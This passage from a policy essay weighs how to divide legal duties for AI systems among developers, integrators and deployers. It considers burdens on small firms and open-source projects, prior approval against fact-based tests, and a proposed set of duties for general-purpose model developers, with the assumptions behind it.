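Small firms suffer most from duties with a high fixed cost. A two-person integrator may not be able to pay for a lawyer to rebut a mistaken presumption. Scaling duties to a firm's capacity, as Australia does, helps, but a small firm should still be responsible for a danger it creates deliberately. It may be enough for a volunteer open-source project to publish known flaws and provide an address for reports. A duty to monitor every copy would probably end the project without making existing copies safer.

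Delay deprives people of products that would help them. CERRE warns that uncertainty about duties could deter the use of AI in healthcare and education. Requiring approval in advance delays even careful firms, while fact-based tests let them start at once but leave them less certain of their duties. This favours requiring approval for a few dangerous uses that an authority can test, and applying lighter rules to uses where the authority can correct mistakes later.

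### A combination for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, company duties and lasting developer duties make the best base, with a fact-based test for the systems built on them:

- The largest developers would owe security, testing and incident-reporting duties as companies, including for models they use only internally or release openly.
- Every commercial model developer would have to investigate reported faults, warn known customers and repair the models it still supports.
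- One firm would lead on each high-risk system before release. Facts and control would decide which, and the vendor would be presumed responsible if the records were unclear.
- Anyone who deliberately removed safeguards would answer for that change, whatever the firm's size or the compute used.
- Contracts could divide ordinary costs, but no firm could make a customer indemnify it for breaching its own safety duties.

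This combination gives each firm tasks it can perform and does not require approval for every use, which would overwhelm any authority. The integrator would still test the ranking, and the employer would still supervise its recruiters. If the integrator gave up its role, the developer would keep its duties for the model, and the authority would examine whether the integrator had also given up control.

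It assumes that the most dangerous models come mainly from a small number of companies that authorities can identify and reach. If distillation lets small laboratories build equally dangerous models cheaply, company thresholds will miss them, and the law will need triggers based on what a model can do. It also assumes that authorities have enough technical staff to check facts and enough power to obtain records from abroad. Where an authority has resources like Colorado's 0.4 of an employee, simpler rules would work better, even if they sometimes placed obligations on the wrong firm.
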